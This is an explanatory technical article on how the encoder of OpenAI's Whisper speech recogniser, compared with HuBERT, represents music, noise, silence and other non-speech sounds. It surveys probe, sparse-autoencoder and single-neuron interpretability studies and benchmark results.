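# How Speech Encoders Represent Music, Noise, Silence and Other Non-Speech Sounds

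## Whisper's encoder and the tools for reading it

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into text. Most current systems use a neural network, and many of those networks have an encoder, which turns the audio into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes text from those vectors. Whisper, a family of speech recognition models that OpenAI released in September 2022, has this design. Its purpose is to write down words, but recordings also contain music, laughter, coughs, traffic and near silence, and the encoder has to produce vectors for those parts too.

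Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a network represent, have examined these vectors to find out whether the encoder retains information about such sounds and at which layer it separates them from speech. This matters in practice because developers use Whisper's encoder to process audio for larger voice systems, and those systems lose whatever information the encoder discards.

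### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. Whisper first computes a log-mel spectrogram, a grid of the sound's energy, on a logarithmic scale, in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitch. Each column covers 25 milliseconds and a new column starts every 10 milliseconds, so each window has 3,000 columns. Two convolution layers, which slide small filters along the time axis, then combine neighbouring columns. The second layer's filters move two columns at a time, which leaves 1,500 frames, one for every 20 milliseconds.

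The frames then pass through a stack of transformer layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a frame take in information from other frames, and a feed-forward part, which processes each frame separately. Both parts add their results to a running vector for the frame, called the residual stream. In the code that OpenAI (2022) released with the models, the encoder's attention has no mask, so every frame can draw on the whole 30 seconds. The vector for a silent frame may therefore carry information about a laugh two seconds earlier.

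The family comes in five sizes. The decoder always has as many layers as the encoder.

| Model | Encoder layers | Width of a frame's vector | Feed-forward neurons per layer | Parameters, whole model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 4 | 384 | 1,536 | 39 million |
| base | 6 | 512 | 2,048 | 74 million |
| small | 12 | 768 | 3,072 | 244 million |
| medium | 24 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 769 million |
| large | 32 | 1,280 | 5,120 | 1,550 million |

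The decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the encoder's output and the text so far to predict each one. Radford and colleagues call it an audio-conditional language model. Like other language models, it has learned which words tend to follow which, independently of the sound.

OpenAI's code pads clips shorter than 30 seconds with zeros, so a five-second recording reaches the encoder as five seconds of sound and 25 of digital silence. The code also raises any spectrogram value more than 80 decibels below the window's loudest point to that 80-decibel floor. The padding after loud speech is therefore set to 80 decibels below the speech's loudest point, while a wholly silent clip has the value −1.5 in every cell of the spectrogram. The encoder gets different inputs for these two kinds of silence.

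### What the training rewarded

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. The audio was cut into 30-second segments, and the model learned to predict the text of each, without labels for non-speech sounds such as a barking dog. Radford and colleagues left the transcripts nearly raw but removed those that looked like the output of other speech recognisers, such as ones with no capitals or no commas.

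There are still reasons to expect some trace of the dog in the encoder. The simplest is that the encoder has room for it. Each frame brings in two new columns of the spectrogram, or 160 numbers, and Whisper small has 768 numbers to hold them. The training objective also doesn't penalise the encoder for keeping information that the decoder never uses, so at least the early layers have no need to discard the background, though later layers may overwrite it.

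Whisper's robustness to noise is a less certain reason to think its encoder represents background sounds. Radford and colleagues added white noise and recorded pub noise to clean speech, and compared Whisper with 14 models trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Many of the 14 made fewer errors than Whisper when the noise was faint, but all of them made more once the pub noise came within 10 decibels of the speech. An encoder could achieve this robustness by removing the noise, or by representing it separately so that later layers can discount it, and word error rates don't show which happens. Researchers have since trained classifiers that identify background sounds from Whisper's frozen layers, which favours the second possibility.

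Radford and colleagues kept segments without speech in the training set, at a reduced rate, and trained the decoder to output a special no-speech token for them in the position where it would otherwise name the language. The decoder has written nothing yet for the window when it predicts this token, so the encoder's output has to contain something that separates speech from its absence. A string quartet, a dishwasher and an empty room all get the same token, so this part of the training doesn't train the encoder to tell them apart.

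OpenAI's 2022 code names the no-speech token "no captions", which suggests that clips got this label because they had no transcript, not because someone had listened to them. If so, uncaptioned speech counted as non-speech in training, and a song with captioned lyrics counted as speech. Whisper would then have learned to separate captioned from uncaptioned audio, which is close to separating speech from everything else but not identical.

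### Musical notes, brackets and the claim that Whisper "never transcribes" sounds

Captions on the internet often contain more than the spoken words. During development, Radford and colleagues found that the models guessed at speakers' names because many transcripts included them. They stopped this by briefly fine-tuning the models on transcripts without names.

OpenAI's software blocks other annotations by default. Before the decoder chooses each token, the software sets the scores of a fixed list of symbols to minus infinity, so the model cannot write them whatever the audio contains. According to documentation on Mintlify, the list covers musical notes, speaker tags in square brackets and stage directions in parentheses. The model cannot write "[laughter]" because the opening bracket is blocked, but it can still write "laughter". Hugging Face, where many researchers download Whisper, includes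 a similar list with its copy of the large model. In *Allow single quotes "'" and hyphens "-"*, sanchit-gandhi removed apostrophes and hyphens from that list because OpenAI's own code permits them. Users of OpenAI's code can turn the block off by passing an empty list.

Whisper's default output often contains only words, partly because a block stops the decoder from choosing certain symbols, including musical notes. OpenAI would have had little reason to suppress musical notes unless the model tended to write them, and a decoder that writes them at the right moments must be getting some sign of music from the encoder. This is an inference from the list of blocked symbols, which doesn't show how often the training captions contained them or how accurately the model would place them. Measuring that accuracy would require running Whisper without the block on labelled audio and counting how often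 it places the symbols correctly. The block doesn't affect work on the encoder, since it acts only on the decoder's choice of token.

Whisper also sometimes writes fluent, invented sentences for audio in which nobody speaks. OpenAI's guard against this is the no-speech token. The default settings block this token from appearing in transcripts, but the code reads its probability at the decoder's first step. Radford and colleagues found that this probability alone was not reliable enough, so they dropped a window only if its no-speech probability was above 0.6 and the average log-probability of its text was below −1, which means that the decoder gave its own tokens a typical probability of less than about 37%. On long recordings of speech, adding this rule lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%. The rule can miss invented text because, as Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026)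 point out in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, such text often comes with high confidence and a low no-speech probability.

### HuBERT, a model that never saw a transcript

Whatever Whisper represents about music or laughter could come from the captions it was trained on, so it is useful to compare it with a model trained without captions. The usual choice is HuBERT, which has an encoder but no decoder. Its training is self-supervised, meaning that the targets come from the audio itself. In the first round, clusters of simple acoustic measurements serve as labels for the frames. The training procedure hides stretches of the audio, and the model has to predict the labels of the hidden frames from the surrounding audio. The trained model then supplies new labels for the next round. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues,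 2026), the broadest study of both models so far, describes HuBERT as trained on 60,000 hours of English speech. However, the study used the 12-layer base model, whose file name suggests that it was trained on only the 960 hours of LibriSpeech.

HuBERT was trained without a no-speech label or captions, and its training set of read speech contains little music. If HuBERT responds to laughter, that response must come from learning to predict hidden audio. The comparison with Whisper is limited because the two models differ in training objective, amount of data and kind of data. If Whisper has a music feature that HuBERT lacks, the cause could be the captions or simply the presence of music in Whisper's training audio.

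### Neurons and superposition

The simplest thing to inspect in either model is a single neuron. The feed-forward part of a layer uses a matrix to expand a frame's vector to four times its width, applies the GELU function to every coordinate, and uses another matrix to return the vector to its original width. GELU leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the widened vector. Whisper small's encoder has 36,864 neurons.

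Sadov's *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* gives the standard argument for examining MLP neurons rather than the 768 numbers of the residual stream. Layers read from and write to the stream through arbitrary matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no particular reason to mean anything. GELU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' inputs would change what the model computes. This makes training somewhat more likely to align individual neurons with useful distinctions.

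Still, neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a flat plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If the first two are present together, each reads 0.5 where it should read 1. The three features fit into two dimensions, but they interfere whenever more than one is active. This interference does little harm when most features are absent most of the time. Sneezes, sirens and guitar chords meet that condition fairly well in a training set of mostly speech, which makes superposition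 in Whisper plausible but does not show that it occurs.

### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether one chosen property can be read from a model's activations. The researcher freezes the model, runs labelled audio through it, collects the activation *h* at some layer and trains a classifier with one weight per coordinate:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the sound belongs to the class, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. For Whisper small, the classifier has 769 trained numbers. It can do little more than draw a flat boundary through the activation space. The classifier is deliberately this simple, so if it succeeds, the model has already largely separated the classes.

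Most probes in this field make one prediction per clip, so the 1,500 frames must first be combined into a single vector. In their work on invented transcripts, Aparin and colleagues average the frames over time. A half-second cough fills only 25 of the 1,500 frames, so it contributes little to the average. They score the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing.

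A linear boundary is useful because it supplies a direction along which researchers can push activations while the model runs. This intervention is needed to show that the model uses the information, because a probe that detects traffic noise from layer 6 would be just as accurate if every later layer ignored it. Music and silence already look different in the spectrogram, so high probe accuracy means little without a comparison, such as the same classifier trained on the raw spectrogram or on an untrained network's activations.

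### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that every entry will stand for one recognisable thing. Given the activation *x* of one frame, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

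The list *f* has one number for each dictionary entry, its strength at this frame. The columns of the matrix W_dec are the directions of the entries, *b_enc* and *b_dec* are constants, and x̂ is the attempted copy of *x*. Training lowers the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the two:

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The function σ enforces sparsity. Older designs use ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and add to the loss a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The top-k rule enforces sparsity more directly by keeping the *k* largest entries of *f* and setting the rest to zero.

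As a toy example, suppose a frame's activation has only four numbers, *x* = (1.9, 2.4, 0.6, 0.7), the dictionary has six entries, and *k* = 2. For simplicity, the encoding step scores each entry by its overlap with *x*, and both constants are zero.

| Entry | Direction | Score | After top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0) | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
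| 4 | (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | −0.30 | 0 |
| 6 | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | −0.20 | 0 |

The copy is 3.06 times the first direction plus 0.92 times the third, or x̂ = (1.836, 2.448, 0.552, 0.736). The loss is 0.01, about 0.1% of the squared length of *x*. Suppose a researcher plays the clips on which entry 1 is strongest and hears speech in all of them, then does the same for entry 3 and hears laughter. The researcher could then describe the frame as a lot of speech with a little laughter. These labels come from listening to the clips, since training produces only numbers. With k = 1, the description would leave out the laughter and the loss would rise to about 0.86. A tight limit on the number of entries tends to lose faint sounds that occur under loud ones.

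In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each encoder layer. For Whisper small, each autoencoder has 6,144 dictionary entries, eight times the width of the model's vectors. They set k = 50 and used batch-top-k, which applies the limit across a whole batch of frames, so 50 is the average per frame and a busy frame can use more entries than a quiet one. The training audio was about 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. This mixture matters because an autoencoder trained only on speech would be unlikely to learn entries for birdsong, even if Whisper represents it.

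Whether these methods work better than a probe depends on the task. Aparin and colleagues acknowledge that results from text models are mixed, and that one careful comparison found no advantage over linear probes in several classification tasks. Probes are much less useful for finding sounds that nobody thought to label.

### The recurring sound collections

Six collections supply most of the test audio:

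- ESC-50: 2,000 environmental recordings of five seconds each, in 50 classes such as dog, rain and sneezing.
- AudioSet: Google's collection of about two million ten-second clips from YouTube, with labels for several hundred kinds of sound.
- FSD50K: about 51,000 clips of sound events with human labels, from the sharing site Freesound.
- MUSAN: a corpus of music, speech and noise; its noise part has 930 clips.
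- WHAM!: background noise from places such as cafés and bars, made for mixing with speech.
- LibriSpeech: English audiobook readings with transcripts, the usual check that an intervention has not damaged recognition.

Some of these datasets are only loosely "non-speech". In their study of invented transcripts, Aparin and colleagues removed 2,359 of FSD50K's 40,966 training clips to keep out speech-like material. ESC-50 and FSD50K also label whole clips, so a recording labeled "cough" may be mostly room tone, and a feature that is active throughout it may be responding to the room tone.

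## Classifying background sounds from Whisper's frozen layers

*Whisper-AT* (Gong, Khurana and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether Whisper copes with noise by removing it in the encoder. Engineers often try to make speech recognisers noise-invariant, so that a sentence produces the same vectors whether or not a dog barks during it. If Whisper's encoder were noise-invariant, its vectors would contain no information about the barking, and a classifier trained on them could only guess whether a dog had barked.

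### One classifier per layer

The team froze the encoder of Whisper large, ran the ESC-50 clips through it and trained a separate linear classifier on each of its 32 layers. Random guessing among the 50 sound classes would be right 2% of the time. They ran the same test on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two speech models that learn from unlabelled audio, including versions fine-tuned for transcription.

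Whisper's layers gave the highest accuracy. In HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, accuracy fell with depth, which suggests that these models discard background information as they process speech. Whisper's deeper layers kept this information, and the last layer alone gave 87.0% accuracy.

To get better results from the frozen encoder, Gong and colleagues let the classifier use a weighted average of all the layers, with weights learned in training, and then replaced the linear classifier with a small transformer. They also tested on AudioSet, which is harder because it has 527 labels and a clip can have several at once. AudioSet results are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which measures how near the top the classifier ranks the clips that contain each sound, averaged over all labels. A perfect score is 100. They trained on AudioSet twice, once on a balanced subset of about 20,000 clips and once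 on the full two million.

| Model | What was trained | ESC-50 accuracy (%) | AudioSet mAP, small set | AudioSet mAP, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large, frozen | Linear classifier, last layer | 87.0 | 20.6 | 20.3 |
| Whisper large, frozen | Linear classifier, weighted average of layers | 90.2 | 25.7 | 32.4 |
| Whisper large, frozen | Transformer, weighted average of layers | 91.0 | 32.1 | 41.0 |
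| Whisper large, frozen | Transformer over time and over layers | 91.7 | 32.8 | 41.5 |
| HuBERT X-Large, frozen | Linear classifier, weighted average of layers | 82.2 | 18.5 | not run |
| wav2vec2-Large-Robust, frozen | Linear classifier, weighted average of layers | 78.5 | 18.1 | not run |
| AST, a dedicated sound tagger | The whole model | 88.8 | 34.7 | 45.9 |

The AudioSet columns qualify the claim that Whisper keeps sound information through its last layer. Training on a hundred times more clips did not improve the linear classifier on that layer, so a shortage of examples was not the limit. Adding the other layers raised the score by 12 points on the full set. The last layer therefore holds enough information to classify 50 fairly distinct sounds, but much of the finer detail is easier to read from earlier layers.

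Whisper's lead over HuBERT also shrinks when a classifier can use every layer. HuBERT X-Large reached 82.2% on ESC-50, eight points below Whisper in the same set-up, so its layers still contain a good deal of information about non-speech sounds.

The best layer depends on the sound. For each ESC-50 class, Gong and colleagues found the layer whose classifier had the highest F1, a score that combines how many of the clips given a label belong to that class with how many of the class's clips get the label. These layers were spread over the encoder, but the exact layer for any one sound means little, because each class has only 40 clips and one clip can decide between neighbouring layers. The spread led the team to add a second transformer that weights the layers differently for each clip in their final design. This gained only about one point on AudioSet over a fixed weighting when both transformers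 had the same width.

The design adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run Whisper because it shortens each layer's output from 500 frames to 25 for a ten-second clip and narrows each vector from 1,280 numbers to 512. Gong and other colleagues soon connected the same layers to the language model LLaMA in *Joint Audio and Speech Understanding* (2023).

A transformer with 7 million weights can learn to identify sound classes that Whisper's features don't clearly separate, so its score is weaker evidence of how Whisper organises sounds than the linear scores are. Gong and colleagues reported no control with an untrained encoder or the raw spectrogram, leaving the comparison with HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 as the only substitute. The linear classifiers also use every coordinate at once and don't show which units carry the information. Sadov studied that question with single neurons and dictionary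 features.

### Training audio or captions?

Whisper's lead over HuBERT could come from its captions or from its more varied training audio, and more recent evidence suggests that the audio accounts for part of it. In *JASPER*, George and colleagues (2026) trained a HuBERT model on 2,000 hours of audio, split equally between LibriSpeech speech and AudioSet clips. They used linear classifiers on a weighted sum of all layers to compare it with the official model, which was trained on about 1,000 hours of speech alone.

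Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 80.6% on ESC-50 and from 74.0% to 91.9% on GTZAN, a collection of music clips in ten genres. The new model was trained without captions, so captions aren't needed for a large improvement on music. Both the amount and the kind of audio differed, but 1,000 extra hours alone seem unlikely to explain an 18-point gain on genre.

### Recognition "conditioned on" the noise

Gong and colleagues rejected noise invariance as the explanation for Whisper's robustness to noise because its encoder held information about the noise. They proposed that Whisper first encodes the background sound and then transcribes the speech conditioned on the type of noise. The model would then interpret the same smeared consonant differently depending on whether rain or a vacuum cleaner smeared it. Other engineers had supplied the noise type to a recogniser as an extra input, but Whisper would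 have learned to infer it from its varied training recordings.

They tested this class by class. For each of the 50 sounds they computed the F1 of the classifier on Whisper's last layer. They also mixed the sound into LibriSpeech recordings and measured how much the word error rate rose:

rise = WER at −10 dB − WER at 20 dB

At 20 dB, which the team treated as clean speech, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At −10 dB, the noise has ten times the power of the speech.

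Sounds that the classifier identified well tended to do less damage to Whisper's transcripts. Some sounds were easy to classify but still ruined the transcript, while few were hard to classify and did little harm. Gong and colleagues therefore called the potential ability to recognise a sound a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness to it. They expected some easily classified sounds to ruin transcripts, since some noises overlap so heavily with speech that no recogniser could recover the words.

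Tagging ability and robustness were also linked across models. Larger Whisper models were both better at tagging and more robust than smaller ones. Whisper base, with 74 million parameters, outperformed HuBERT X-Large, with 964 million, on both measures.

A scatter plot is not enough to support the word "necessary." Most classes fit the pattern, but not all, and a third property could produce it, most obviously duration. ESC-50 includes steady sounds such as rain and brief ones such as a mouse click, which leaves most of the words uncovered however loud it is. If clicks are also easier to identify than one steady hiss among several, the plot would slope the same way even for a model that didn't use the sound's identity. In comparisons between models, the obvious third property is training data, because varied recordings could teach both skills separately.

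Gong and colleagues concluded only that a robust recogniser doesn't have to be noise-invariant. They did not rule out that invariance helps, and they still thought it a practical goal for teams with little data.

### Does Whisper use what the classifier reads?

A small piece of notation makes the gap in the argument easier to see. Suppose that the encoder's vector for a frame is a sum

h = s + n

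where *s* depends on the words and *n* on the background. Real vectors won't split this neatly. Under strict invariance *n* is zero. A classifier that names the sound shows that *n* is not zero, and that result rules strict invariance out, at least for the clips it was trained on.

Whisper may condition on the noise, meaning that its decoder processes *s* differently depending on *n*. But the classifiers would score just as well if *n* lay in directions that the decoder's attention barely uses. Removing *n* while Whisper transcribes noisy speech would distinguish these cases, since the word error rate should rise only if Whisper conditions on the noise. Gong and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

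The classifiers were also applied to clips without speech. A clip of rain gives the encoder no words to represent, so its last layer might represent the rain less well if someone were also talking. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), classifiers trained on Whisper's encoder layers told clean speech from noisy speech with 58.4% accuracy at layer 0 and 90.0% at layer 27. So information about noise survives alongside speech and becomes easier to detect in deeper layers, which is hard to reconcile with the encoder gradually removing noise. Because the test only separated clean speech from noisy speech, it doesn't show whether the encoder also represents what made the noise. Later work with sparse autoencoders also looks at mixtures of speech and noise.

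Some results seem to fit the invariant account better. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) examines a measure that engineers use to judge generated audio. The measure uses an encoder to turn two sets of clips into vectors, fits a Gaussian to each set and computes the distance between the two Gaussians. The researchers averaged the output of Whisper's last layer over time and found that the resulting vectors changed only slightly when they added noise or reverberation to the audio.

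This is compatible with the classifier results. Distance sums the change over all 1,280 coordinates, while a linear classifier can weight the few directions that matter and ignore the rest. An encoder can therefore be nearly invariant to noise as measured by distance and still contain plenty of noise information that a linear classifier can read. Invariance is a matter of degree, and a small share of the variation in Whisper's last layer seems to reflect the background.

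One piece of evidence for conditioning comes from a model trained to represent the talker's voice jointly with the speech. *Incorporating Talker Identity Aids With Improving Speech Recognition in Adversarial Environments* (2024) compared this model with Whisper on speech played over the babble of eight other people. Whisper was better without noise, but its errors climbed much faster from a signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 dB downward. At −10 dB its character error rate was 3, against 1 for the joint model. A rate of 3 means three wrong or extra characters for each character in the reference, so Whisper was probably transcribing the babble or inventing text. Learning about the target voice may have helped the joint model, although this gave it no information about the noise.

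Language models often fail to use the sound information in a frozen encoder's output, at least in the one setting where researchers have measured this carefully. In *Where Does the Sound Go?*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected frozen encoders, including Whisper tiny and small, to the language model Qwen3.5-4B through a trained adapter. They compared a linear classifier on the encoder with the language model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the same clips. For Whisper small, the classifier averaged 83.3% over 15 tasks and the language model 38.1%. The largest gap was on NSynth, a set of single instrument notes, where the classifier scored 97% and the language model 14%.

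The information was still readable at the language model's last layer, so neither the adapter nor the layers above had destroyed it. Retraining only the output weights for the answer letters raised accuracy by 30 to 42 points on average, depending on the encoder. Whisper's own decoder should fit its encoder better than Qwen does, because the two were trained together. But the experiment shows that high classifier accuracy is weak evidence that a model uses the information, and the conditioned account depends on that inference.

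### Where Whisper stands in 2025 and 2026

Several teams have since included Whisper in general benchmarks. Zhang, Dinkel and colleagues (2025), in *X-ARES*, compared 13 encoders on 22 tasks, half of them about speech or the human voice. With one trained layer on top, Whisper base came second with a weighted average of 0.646, behind Dasheng, a general audio encoder, at 0.696. Much of that score came from its speech results, since all the speech encoders did much worse on sound and music. When the team instead classified clips by looking up the most similar vectors, with no trained layer, Whisper scored 0.301 and came ninth. This again fits the idea that Whisper holds sound information in directions that contribute little to overall similarity.

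Scores on ESC-50 itself are far below the 87.0% from *Whisper-AT*. In *Whisper-AuT* (2026), Qiu, Zhu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the time-averaged output of Whisper large-v3, a later version, and got 54.5%. In *MiDashengLM* (2025), Xiaomi's MiLM Plus team tested the same model with X-ARES and got 62.5%. *CodecBench* (2025), a comparison of systems that compress audio, used Whisper small as a baseline and reported 56.7%.

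Newer tests replace the classifier with a language model. In *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models*, Dinkel, Zhou and colleagues (2026) froze each team's encoder and trained an adapter and a small language model to write the label as text. George and colleagues used the same framework.

| Study | Whisper model | What read the encoder | ESC-50 accuracy (%) |
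|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | large | Linear classifier, last layer | 87.0 |
| Qiu and colleagues | large-v3 | Linear classifier, averaged over time | 54.5 |
| *MiDashengLM* | large-v3 | One trained layer (X-ARES) | 62.5 |
| *CodecBench* | small | Trained classifier | 56.7 |
| George and colleagues | base | Small language model | 63 |
| Dinkel and colleagues, best Whisper-only entry | not stated | Small language model | 72.0 |

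None of these papers explains why results for one family of models on one dataset differ by more than 30 points. Padding might contribute, since an average over Whisper's whole window is five-sixths padding for a five-second ESC-50 clip. Gong and colleagues used 500 frames for a ten-second clip, which suggests that they left the padding out.

The only direct test of this idea supports it modestly at best. *VocSim* (2025), a benchmark that compares sounds without training a classifier, averaged Whisper's frames with and without the padding, tried four other ways of combining them, and found a fairly narrow range of results. Padding could still matter more in the studies above, which trained linear classifiers. Those studies also used different versions of Whisper and put different amounts of effort into tuning their classifiers. Qiu and colleagues used one fixed learning rate and tested on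 a single fifth of the clips, while Gong and colleagues tested on each fifth in turn.

HuBERT's scores vary just as much between protocols. George and colleagues report 77.5% for it with a linear classifier on all layers and 39% in the language-model framework. Scores depend on both the model and the protocol, so only comparisons within one protocol are very informative.

Whisper still leads other speech encoders when all are tested under the same protocol. In the comparison by George and colleagues, Whisper base scored 63% on ESC-50, against 39% for HuBERT and 34% for WavLM, a similar self-supervised model. On UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises, they scored 74%, 54% and 48%, respectively. Whisper base scored highest of the seven encoders on both Freesound collections and on one of the two music-genre sets, while Dasheng was ahead on ESC-50 (75%) and UrbanSound8K (83%).

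Jo and colleagues found that Whisper also beat three neural codecs. Classifiers on the codecs averaged between 46% and 62% over the 15 tasks, against 83.3% for Whisper small. Codecs must keep enough detail to rebuild the waveform, so their vectors very likely contain the sound's identity in some form, but a linear classifier can extract it more easily from Whisper's vectors.

Whisper is now well behind encoders whose training included descriptions of sounds. The MiLM Plus team trained Dasheng to support captions that cover speech, sound and music together. It reached 94.3% on ESC-50 and beat Whisper large-v3 on 18 of the 22 X-ARES tasks. Whisper's four wins were all on speech tasks: transcription, language identification, keyword spotting and speaker counting. Xiaomi's researchers built Dasheng, X-ARES and the challenge framework, so the ranking warrants some caution, but Qiu and colleagues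 at Salesforce independently reached a similarly low figure for Whisper.

The Whisper-only entry came eighth in the challenge's classification ranking. The top three teams scored 91% to 92% on ESC-50 with encoders taken from audio language models, including Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Both encoders are descended from Whisper, so the leaders' advantage comes largely from further training Whisper's design on sounds.

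Qiu and colleagues showed that little of that training is needed. They fine-tuned large-v3 on about 20 million samples, of which 10% were environmental sounds and 10% music, each with a written caption. The fine-tuning took about 23 hours on eight graphics processors. Accuracy on ESC-50 rose from 54.5% to 77.5%, and keyword spotting did not get worse (87.6% before, 88.3% after). They attribute the original weakness to training "exclusively on speech data", which isn't quite right, because Whisper's training set included some segments without speech, though all had the same no-speech token as their target.

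Whisper's results on music depend heavily on the task. In classifying GTZAN's genres, Whisper large-v3 scored 81.0% in the test by Qiu and colleagues and 71.8% in *MiDashengLM*. On MAESTRO, which tests naming the piano notes in each second, it scored 0.0, while the caption-trained Dasheng scored 54.5. The zero may only mean that the classifier's confidence never reached the threshold for reporting a note.

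*Music Flamingo* (2025) also found a weakness with pitch. Classifiers on the encoders of Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 identified genre accurately but were comparatively poor at identifying a piece's musical key, even after the caption training. This may be partly because Whisper's spectrogram uses 25-millisecond slices, which can't separate frequencies much closer than 40 Hz, while neighbouring notes around middle C are only about 16 Hz apart. The notes' overtones are farther apart, which helps somewhat, but Whisper's frequency bands are wider at those higher frequencies.

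## Hand-labelled neurons and dictionary features in Whisper

Ellena Reid and Sadov looked for individual neurons and features in Whisper that respond to recognisable sounds before any formal study of which encoder units carry information about background sounds. Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, studied Whisper tiny. Sadov repeated her work in late 2024, then looked for responses to background sounds in Whisper large.

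Both published their work as blog posts, and neither reported error rates or checks by a second listener. Aparin and colleagues later called earlier work of this kind "informal Whisper analyses", which seems fair. Still, Sadov's list was an early attempt to name single sound features inside Whisper, and larger studies have yet to settle questions about some of its labels.

### Naming a unit by its strongest clips

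To label a unit by hand, a researcher runs a large set of clips through the encoder, records the unit's value at every frame, and sorts the clips by the unit's highest value in each. They then listen to the top few clips and write down what the clips have in common. Reid used 10,000 two-second clips, about five and a half hours of audio, and amplified the sound around the frame where the unit peaked so that she could hear what coincided with the peak.

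This assumes that the cause of a peak lies close to it in time, which isn't guaranteed because every frame can draw on the whole 30-second window. Reid's other experiments partly support this assumption. Discussing the version she posted on the forum LessWrong as EllenaR (2023), she reported that about four of the six attention heads in each layer of Whisper tiny could be limited to the ten nearest frames on either side, or 0.2 seconds, without harming the transcript. (A head is one of several attention patterns that a layer computes in parallel.) One or two heads per layer reached further.

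Reid and Sadov both started with feed-forward neurons, where the GELU activation gives a single neuron some chance of matching a single sound. Neurons are also convenient because researchers can listen to the sounds that activate them without training anything first.

### Reid's fifty neurons

Reid labelled 40 of the first 50 neurons (out of 1,536) in the third of Whisper tiny's four encoder layers. By her labels, 37 responded to speech sounds, such as "m", "th" and "w", or to fragments such as "the" and "air". Of the other three, neurons 6 and 12 responded to noise ("white noise" in the forum version) and neuron 38 to a microphone turning on.

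The neurons are listed in no meaningful order, so the first 50 are roughly a random sample of the layer. Three in 50 would correspond to about 90 neurons in the whole layer, but with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 250.

That range depends on the clips. Reid gave only the size of the collection, but she used the same clips to label neurons in the decoder. The examples she printed there were all transcribed speech. If the collection was mostly speech, a neuron that responds to barking would have had few barks to respond to, and might have ended up with a speech label or none. Reid acknowledged that drawing clips from a dataset could bias the labels towards whatever it contains. She suggested instead generating the sound that most excites a neuron, as researchers do with images.

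Neuron 38 shows how much a label can depend on the listener and the clips. In the notes to *FREUD*, the code that Sadov released, its label is "the start of an exclamation", followed by a question mark. Sadov searched LibriSpeech, whose recordings of people reading contain exclamations but seldom the sound of a microphone turning on. That sound, which is Reid's label for the neuron, and a sudden exclamation both begin with a jump from quiet to loud, so the neuron may respond to the jump. Neither label would then be quite right, and one of Reid's three non-speech neurons would detect sudden onsets, including those in speech.

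Listening only to the strongest clips can also miss other sounds that a neuron responds to. Neuron 3 responded to a hard "c" at its highest values, but Reid found "g" when she played clips from a lower range. Neuron 1 similarly responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different activation levels. She took this as evidence that the neurons are polysemantic. Sadov was less convinced about neuron 1, because these sounds are similar and a lower value might mean a less certain "j". The same ambiguity arises when a feature responds strongly to laughter and weakly to coughing.

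Reid also trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, and the dictionary features she named again corresponded to speech sounds, including "r", "n" and "p". She found nothing recognisable by ear in the first two layers and guessed that they respond to frequency patterns. Linear probes suggested that the last two layers separate speech from non-speech, but she gave no accuracy figures. In reply to a question, Reid said that Whisper produced either no transcript or unrelated, invented text for nature sounds, music or laughter.

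### When strong negative values mark the same sound

Sadov searched for the most negative values of neuron 0, which Reid had labelled "m", and found that those clips also contained "m". If the neuron encoded "m" in a straightforward way, a high positive value should mean that an "m" is present and a strongly negative value should mean that it is absent. The notes to *FREUD* describe a similar match for the rest of the first 50 neurons. The pattern was less clear for neuron 1, whose negative values fell mostly on "s" sounds, though small negative values also appeared just before and after its strong positive peaks. Sadov concluded that single neurons probably don't give the simple, linear code one would hope for.

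The shape of GELU may explain part of this. Both researchers read the neurons after GELU had acted on them, and GELU is

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. The function has a dip on its negative side:

| Input to GELU | Output |
|---|---|
| −3 | −0.004 |
| −2 | −0.046 |
| −0.75 | −0.170 |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.841 |
| 3 | 2.996 |

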